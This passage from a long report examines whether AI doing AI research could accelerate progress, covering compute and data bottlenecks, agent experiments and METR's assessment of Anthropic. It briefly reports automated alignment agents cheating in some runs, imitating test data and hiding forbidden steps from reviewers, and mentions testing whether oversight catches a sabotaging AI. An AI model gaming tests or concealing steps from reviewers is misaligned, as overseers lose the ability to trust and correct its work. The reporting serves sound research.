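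The company can't keep halving the length of its training runs forever. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but making each one finish sooner takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. There is therefore probably a minimum cycle time. As in Ord's analysis, this would limit the final speed of an explosion but not prevent one from starting.

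### Dividing the work

Trammell's limit on how many researchers can work together would take effect only once there were more researchers than the available tools could coordinate. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and tools that can coordinate 10,000. If the number of researchers doubles every month and the number the tools can coordinate doubles every two months, the company reaches the limit in just under seven months. After that, the useful workforce doubles every two months, however many more AI researchers the company runs.

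Copies of one model may be especially hard to use in large numbers because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks a hundred copies of Einstein could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He expects companies to eventually build AI teams that are more varied than human ones, since artificial networks are easier to alter than brains. Running every possible experiment at once is not feasible either. For a model with ten trillion parameters, just storing all the possible settings would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

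These arguments all concern a limit that, as Trammell says, researchers have barely studied. Nobody knows whether it is currently a hundred agents per project or a million.

### Data

Better models also need training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement left after accounting for compute came from better data, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. If he is right, historical estimates of r partly measure how quickly people could find, clean and buy good training data. AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre might not be able to sustain that pace.

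Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the effect of updating the model, from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2, with that of updating the training text. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collections draw on the whole internet and use programs trained to pick out the pages that improve a model most. The newer text accounted for most of the gain, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a large study in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, which suggests a smaller role for data.

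The opposing view is that better algorithms reduce the need for data, which would ease a shortage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a model learns as much from the same text as it once would have from a larger amount. But a model also learns more per page when the text is better, so researchers using historical statistics can easily mistake one kind of progress for the other. The difference matters because AI systems doing research could invent better learning methods inside the data centre, but might have to get better data from outside.

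Forethought's essay argues that data will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop progress from accelerating. The amount of data is the smallest problem, since researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Improving its quality is harder, because companies now do this partly by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work, and there will be no such experts once AI surpasses humans. AI would have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for longer. Today's models also learned about transformers from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs, and none of these would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented.

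The essay treats these as constant handicaps. If every doubling of efficiency takes 50 percent longer, the first three doublings in the earlier example with r = 1.25 take 9, 7.8 and 6.8 months instead of 6, 5.2 and 4.5, and each is still shorter than the one before. But the handicap might grow as AI moves further beyond anything people have written. If it rose from 50 to 80 and then 110 percent, the doublings would take 9, 9.4 and 9.5 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. No one has measured whether a constant or a growing handicap is more realistic.

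The essay considers it plausible that a lack of data could also delay full automation itself. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. They might have to record their employees' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

### Which limits come first

The table ranks the limits by the strength of the evidence that they would hold back a company with automated research and fixed chips.

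| Limit | Evidence | When it would start to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that need scale | Controlled experiments, extrapolated a long way | As soon as training runs stop growing |
| Experimental compute | A clear mechanism, but contradictory estimates of σ | After AI labour has grown perhaps tens of times over, if experiments don't get cheaper |
| Training time | Some minimum surely exists, but its length is unknown | When companies can't shorten the cycle further |
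| Data | Conflicting studies of its role in past progress | Already, on the way to full automation |
| Coordination | Almost no measurements | When AI researchers outnumber what the tools can handle |

The data limit would take effect first but ranks fourth in strength of evidence, and it may delay full automation more than it slows progress afterwards. The two compute limits are the most serious for the claim that software alone could sustain an acceleration, because either could push the effective return below 1.

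Companies will keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow nearly 400-fold in five years, enough to ease both compute limits considerably. In six months it would grow only 1.8-fold, so an explosion as fast as the most dramatic forecasts would have to run almost entirely on the chips companies already had.

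## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Most estimates of returns and bottlenecks come from records of human research. Since 2025, several groups have instead given AI systems research tasks and measured how well they did. Most test agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own. Experimenters can control the task, the budget and the starting point, but they usually have to pick work that is short and easy to score.

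### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, its staff give the model some code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

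The comparison between models is sound because the task stayed the same, but the comparison with people is weaker because Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a person would take to reach a multiple of 52. The company also warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a speed-up of real training.

In July 2026 METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to illustrate a new measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 between May 2024 and April 2026, so METR started from code that people had already optimized heavily.

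To estimate the human cost, METR staff interviewed two prolific contestants and had a model estimate the hours behind each entry. They arrived at about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that achieves a 1 percent improvement for $1,000 is ahead of a person, who would have achieved 0.4 percent for the same money. If the agent then finds nothing more, the person catches up at $2,500, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

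METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to cover its running costs and experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested the code. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the code by about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and judged that about 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain came from changes worth accepting.

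These horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. If people need $1,000 for each 1 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Even the highest figure is far below the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates for the total human work on the contest. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so the agents might also have done better if experiments had been cheaper.

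### Why an agent's gains may level off

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why one piece of training code saw a 52-fold gain and another a 1.5 percent gain. It compares research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches, so it picks many apples from an untouched tree and far fewer from one that people have already worked on.

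Suppose 100 equally valuable improvements exist and an agent can find 60 of them. Each $1,000 spent on the agent yields half of the remaining improvements it can find, while each $1,000 spent on people yields a tenth of all remaining improvements.

| Amount spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| $3,000 | 53 | 27 |
| $8,700 | 60 | 60 |
| $17,400 | 60 | 84 |

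The agent's expenditure horizon is $8,700. Doubling that budget yields no more improvements if the company spends it on the agent, but 24 more if the company spends it on people. A company would do best to spend about $3,000 on the agent and then switch to people. At that point, another $1,000 would yield about four more improvements if spent on the agent and about five if spent on people.

The growth models describe the state of research with a single number, algorithmic efficiency, so it makes no difference who found an improvement or how deep it was. Cunningham and Shetty separately track the improvements left within the agent's reach and those left beyond it. In their model, a better agent therefore brings a burst of progress instead of a lasting rise in speed. Human researchers then continue at the same proportional rate as before, from a better starting point. Successive AI models would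 each bring a burst, and frequent releases could make total progress look smooth.

In an extended version of the model, improvements also make the next agent taller, so it can reach more of them. As in the growth models, progress sustains itself only if each gain leads to a larger one. Here that depends on how many improvements lie just above the agent's current reach, so the acceleration can end when agents get to a part of the tree with fewer improvements.

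Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which agents found real but shallow improvements. In March 2026, an agent set up by Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code in two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. In the NanoGPT contest, two improvements from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while Muon, a human-invented method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut it by 21 percent.

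Cunningham and Shetty used such cases to roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Their model can't predict how far the next agent will reach, because they define a "low" apple as whatever an agent can find. The model also leaves out people who use AI to work faster, and discoveries that open up new, easy improvements.

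### Research without an automatic score

In all of these tests, the agent could measure its progress after every change, which isn't possible in much of AI research. To test this kind of work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for their own use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

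They rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 and the one on tables 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course.

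More resources would probably not have fixed the papers, since both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Better criticism might not have helped either. The agents received many AI-written reviews that raised much the same objections as the human experts later did, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, that agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days but failed in similar ways.

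The sample is very small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

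An earlier attempt had a nominally better result. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, took four research ideas through a chain of agents built on 2025 models. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. In one failure, the coding agent treated a long training run as an error and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. People ended most of the failing experiments and helped edit the paper, and the study had no human comparison group.

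The two studies set different standards, so the later rejections do not mean that agents got worse. Engineering problems caused most of Trehan and Chopra's attempts to fail, but did not cause the later rejections. In both studies, the agents showed poor judgement about which experiments were worth running.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the pace of AI. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. In a companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they note that many stubborn bottlenecks would keep the overall speed-up small, as in the arithmetic of partial automation.

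### Automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when people turn an open problem into a set of scores. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents try to correct bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in small language models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one with about half an hour of training on a single chip, and shared their results. They worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure.

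For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

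However, the people had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. That inflation is far too small to explain the difference on deception, but the chance to learn from 150 trials might explain much of it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

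They also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. This suggests that guidance adds little once someone has defined the problem and chosen the tests, which people still did here. The agents also needed supervision. Monitors found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to imitate the test data and to hide forbidden steps from the reviewer.

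In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the related problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance lost through weak supervision in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which seriously limits its use for improving those models.

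### Choosing the next step

Since judgement is the agents' main weakness, Anthropic tried to measure it directly. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) won 64 percent.

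The test used moments at which researchers had chosen badly, which favours the models. In a second set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If those rates held generally, the best model would beat researchers more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than people. The test also covers only single decisions, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed largely because they stuck with poor decisions for days.

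### People working with AI

Companies mostly use AI alongside people, so the most relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it. METR made this comparison in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

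That result comes from tools that are long out of date, but it is still useful as a warning about self-reported uplift, which much of the evidence from inside AI companies depends on.

METR began a larger follow-up trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so its estimates of the time saved are likely too low. Even without these problems, the trial would measure only programming, not AI research as a whole.

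### Does one improvement make the next one cheaper?

These experiments measure how well an AI system does a particular research task. The clearest successes come from tasks with automatic scoring, and even the longest experiments test only one part of developing a new model. Above all, the researchers do not train a more capable successor and then have it do the next round of research.

A direct test would measure whether one improvement makes the next cheaper. Suppose model A spends $1 million doubling the efficiency of its own training, and a company uses the better method to train model B. Both models then attempt the next doubling. If A needs $1.6 million and B needs $1.2 million, B is the better researcher, but the second doubling still costs more than the first. The first improvement has made the next cheaper only if B needs less than $1 million. Including A in the second round shows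 how much of the change in cost comes from the change in researcher and how much from the change in the problem's difficulty.

Several projects come close to part of this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems that Kirgis and colleagues list, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that score best on programming tests become the basis for further versions. This process changes the software around a language model but not the model itself. AIDE2, also on their list, similarly improves the tools and instructions of an automated research loop.

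Kirgis and colleagues also tried a small version of this after their pilot runs, when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' software so that the same failures wouldn't recur. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the underlying problems. Since Anthropic had limited this model's research abilities, the failure is weak evidence about what an unrestricted model could do.

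AlphaEvolve, a Google system built on its Gemini models, found a 23 percent speed-up for a program used in training Gemini. The speed-up helped produce the system's own successors, but it does not show whether they found the next improvement more easily. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it had become a better researcher.

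The NanoGPT contest provides some evidence on how the work needed for each improvement changes, though for human researchers rather than AI systems. METR found that each 1 percent gain in speed took about the same amount of human work while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, close to zero. However, the evidence covers only one doubling of speed on one small model and leaves out most of the earlier research that contestants drew on. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

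### Experiments that would narrow the dispute

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argued that theory and historical statistics had yielded most of what they could and that the debate now needed experiments. They proposed three kinds of experiment, and the results that would favour each side are roughly as follows.

| Experiment | Result that favours acceleration from software alone | Result that favours a stall |
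|---|---|---|
| Give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets | Teams with far less compute progress almost as fast | Progress falls nearly in step with compute |
| Test methods from small training runs in larger ones | The best methods at small scale are also the best at large scale | The ranking changes as models grow |
| Vary training data and algorithms separately | Better algorithms account for most of the gain | Better data account for most of the gain |

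The first experiment could change the estimates substantially. If cutting teams' compute to a quarter slows their progress to 40 percent of the usual rate, compute has a weight of about two-thirds, assuming that progress is proportional to research effort and the Cobb-Douglas formula applies. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the effective return for OpenAI then stays at the earlier estimate of 0.32. If progress slows only to 87 percent of the usual rate, compute's weight is about 0.1 and the effective return rises to about 1.1, just above the threshold.

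A fourfold cut in compute might be too small, since the cases in the earlier table on substitution differ clearly only when labour is very plentiful relative to compute. A company can't easily multiply its researchers by 100, but it could give some teams a hundredth of the usual compute, which changes the ratio by the same amount. It would also have to stop those teams from copying better-equipped colleagues' discoveries, because copying would make compute seem less important than it is.

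Existing results are mixed on whether methods that work in small runs also work at larger scale. Developers of models thousands of times larger than NanoGPT adopted Muon, but the weak-to-strong method lost much of its value on Anthropic's production models. A systematic test would have to include methods that failed in small runs as well as those that succeeded. The experiment on data is the hardest to interpret, because a large role for data would matter less if AI could produce better data itself.

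Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question. Testing whether a method works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

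## What is observed inside AI companies

Experiments on agents cover only small pieces of AI research, whereas AI companies can observe the whole process, including training runs that no outside researcher could afford. However, a company usually adds staff, chips, data and better AI tools in the same months, so it is hard to tell which of them sped up its research. The company also chooses which figures to publish.

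### What the companies count

The simplest measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. It noted that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions a figure of 50 percent of new code at Google.

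AI's share of the code is weak evidence of the pace of research, and the amount of code is somewhat better evidence. Kwa inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code that researchers get more than twice as much done. This inference depends on how coding fits in with the rest of the job. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in a fixed proportion, then a researcher for whom coding became instant could finish at most twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. Faster coding alone therefore couldn't explain an eightfold rise. Either AI also speeds up the other work, or researchers now use extra code in place of some of that work, or much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa rules out the last explanation by assuming that the new code is as good as the old.

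In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that one critic listed the 26 percent figure among reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is.

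Such a steep rise can come from a small improvement in the model. If staff let a model lead a task only once it succeeds nine times in ten, and its success rate on many tasks is slightly below that, a small improvement can qualify it to lead all of those tasks within a few months.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's next goal is to have a model by March 2028 that can advance research on deep learning and alignment.

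These figures can't be used to compare the companies. Google could have a lower share of AI-written code than Anthropic and still get more research help from AI, and it is unclear whether the work of OpenAI's intern would meet Anthropic's standard for work led by Claude.

### Asking staff how much faster they are

A company can also ask its employees how much AI helps them. Surveys are cheap, and METR (2026) argues that researchers can use them to study some questions that would otherwise be intractable. In its survey of AI use, METR asked one question about how much faster people worked with AI tools around March 2026 and three about how much more value they produced.

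How much AI speeds up a task can differ greatly from how much value it adds. A programmer who uses AI to build a charting tool in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast. But if she would never have spent ten hours on that tool, it was probably worth less to her than ten hours of her usual work. METR also asked respondents how they divide their time between activities and how much they use AI in each one, which helps identify the parts of a job that AI has not sped up.

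Anthropic's staff have reported rising productivity gains from its models. In a company survey in spring 2026, they reported an uplift of about fourfold from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked for the considered views of the company and its senior staff on a precisely defined quantity, such as how much faster its researchers were working. By October, staff using the best internal model reported an average uplift of about 12-fold, which The Indian Express describes as double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

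The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Even careful answers could be far off, since the programmers in METR's first randomized trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

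METR criticised a staff survey on model use that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

### From one person's speed to the company's

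Even if the staff estimates were accurate, they would overstate how much faster the company as a whole improves its models. One reason is that people tend to think of the tasks on which they use AI when they make such estimates. If AI makes a researcher 12 times faster on half of their work, they become only 1.8 times faster overall, because the other half takes as long as before.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. The table shows how much research effort would rise if staff really did everything 12 times as fast but the company had no more experimental compute than before. This assumes that the Cobb-Douglas formula applies and that compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI.

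| Uplift across the whole job | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x |
| 6x | 1.8x |
| 12x | 2.3x |

Doubling the uplift from 6 to 12 increases research effort by only 26 percent. Under the other two estimates of compute's weight, an uplift of 12 would multiply effort by 2.8 if the weight is 59 percent and by 1.9 if it is 75 percent.

Better methods are only one source of better models. Suppose half of a company's past progress came from methods and half from steady growth in training compute. If methods now improve 2.3 times as fast and compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress is 1.65 times as fast. To double the overall pace, the company would have to improve its methods three times as fast as before.

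An uplift of 12 is therefore consistent with a company that improves its models about twice as fast as before. But this consistency doesn't confirm either number, since other plausible weights would make an uplift of 5 or 30 fit just as well.

### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues argue that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI has taken over in practice. They propose that companies and outside organisations track other quantities, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people.

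The capital share should rise if a company replaces researchers' work with AI, because the company then spends more on running models and less on salaries. But it would also rise if the company merely ran larger experiments. Records of researchers' time would help distinguish the two cases. If staff spend much less time on coding and the company still produces as much software, AI has probably taken over some of the coding.

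Chan and colleagues also want evidence on the consequences of automation, such as whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research and whether people can still oversee the work. They propose, for example, that a company test whether its usual oversight catches an AI system that has been directed to sabotage experiments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that many of these measures lag behind the automation they track, and that nobody has established what value of any of them would indicate excessive risk. It notes that Anthropic already publishes several such measures without proposing a level that would trigger limits. These are serious weaknesses in a safety rule, but a lagging measure can still help show how much AI has already sped up research.

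### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic combined many of these kinds of data. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to the long extracts in Zvi's article on the assessment, Anthropic gave them

- test scores for internal models, including unreleased ones;
- past data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data efficiency;
- headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
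- internal surveys of uplift, broken down by team;
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met the METR team frequently, collected data and ran analyses. This gave METR expertise it could not get elsewhere, but also meant the company under review did some of the work.

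Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. While the assessment was still under way, METR obtained broader access under a separate arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but could not access customer data or the design of the models.

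### How METR estimated the pace

METR's main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

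The result depends on which models and methods go into it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

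The confidence interval covers random variation within one analysis but not the choice of analysis, and some of METR's alternative analyses give estimates well below 1.5x. An estimate of 1.1x would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate drops to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. This suggests that part of the measured acceleration is specific to Anthropic or to how it scores its own models.

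METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 report because METR included newer, unreleased models. These models also help with the harder problem of distinguishing a faster trend from a single jump. A model that is far better than its predecessor raises the fitted rate of progress for the whole year, even if progress before and after it is no faster than usual.

Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, converted the model's index score into a time horizon of about 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is 2.9 doublings in the two months between Opus 4.6's release and Mythos Preview's announcement. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but says the internal models rule this out.

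Anthropic finished training three of those models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. If Mythos Preview had been an isolated success, its successors should have improved at the old rate. Their scores are good evidence that it was not, but the scores cover only a few months, and nobody outside the company can test the models.

According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, METR found a marked acceleration surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Most of the staff on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled, though they still disagree among themselves.

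### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate would not explain faster progress.

METR tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This figure excludes any help researchers already got from AI before October 2025, which is part of the baseline.

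The evidence for the 80 percent is less direct than the evidence for the acceleration itself. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, but hard to interpret. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

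Faster revenue growth could also explain the acceleration that METR measured. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth therefore rose from 1.7 to 3 doublings per year, an increase of about 80 percent, which is close to the size of METR's acceleration. Revenue pays for experiments, data and staff as well as training runs, so METR's finding on training compute does not rule out an effect of faster spending.

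However, Todd attributes much of the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total's growth would have sped up even if neither company's had. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's own spending accelerated. A better test would compare Anthropic's spending on experiments, data and staff with its progress, before and after October 2025.

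Anthropic's own estimate was more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

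The two organisations were partly making different comparisons. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's main figure compares the current pace with the past pace. If AI multiplies a company's pace by 1.6 and other causes multiply it by 1.2, the company is progressing almost twice as fast as before, but it can still correctly say that AI has not doubled its speed.

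### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It inferred a significant risk that better models would speed up progress even more, which is a weaker claim than saying the acceleration is already self-sustaining.

METR is not confident in this finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. The finding is about a company that keeps buying chips, hiring people and collecting data, so it does not contradict the estimates in which a company with a fixed stock of chips soon stalls.

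### Objections to the assessment

Many of the tests behind the AECI have answers that a computer or a grader can easily check, and AI training works best on such tasks. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". The agents that failed to write acceptable NeurIPS papers were good at engineering but poor at choosing what to do next, so a company's models could improve twice as fast on such an index while their research judgement improved much more slowly. But METR also notes that the AECI has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects were growing.

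The baseline may also be too low, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been slower than normal. METR lists this among the main limitations of its analysis. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and rises by 19 now, but 13 would have been normal. The true acceleration would then be about 1.5x instead of 1.9x. METR also gives reasons the acceleration could be underestimated, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

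Outsiders can't judge these objections well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages and could freely publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also has several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have produced agreement.

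Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and they apply most strongly to the details that would best explain the acceleration. Many of McCandlish's conclusions match METR's. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

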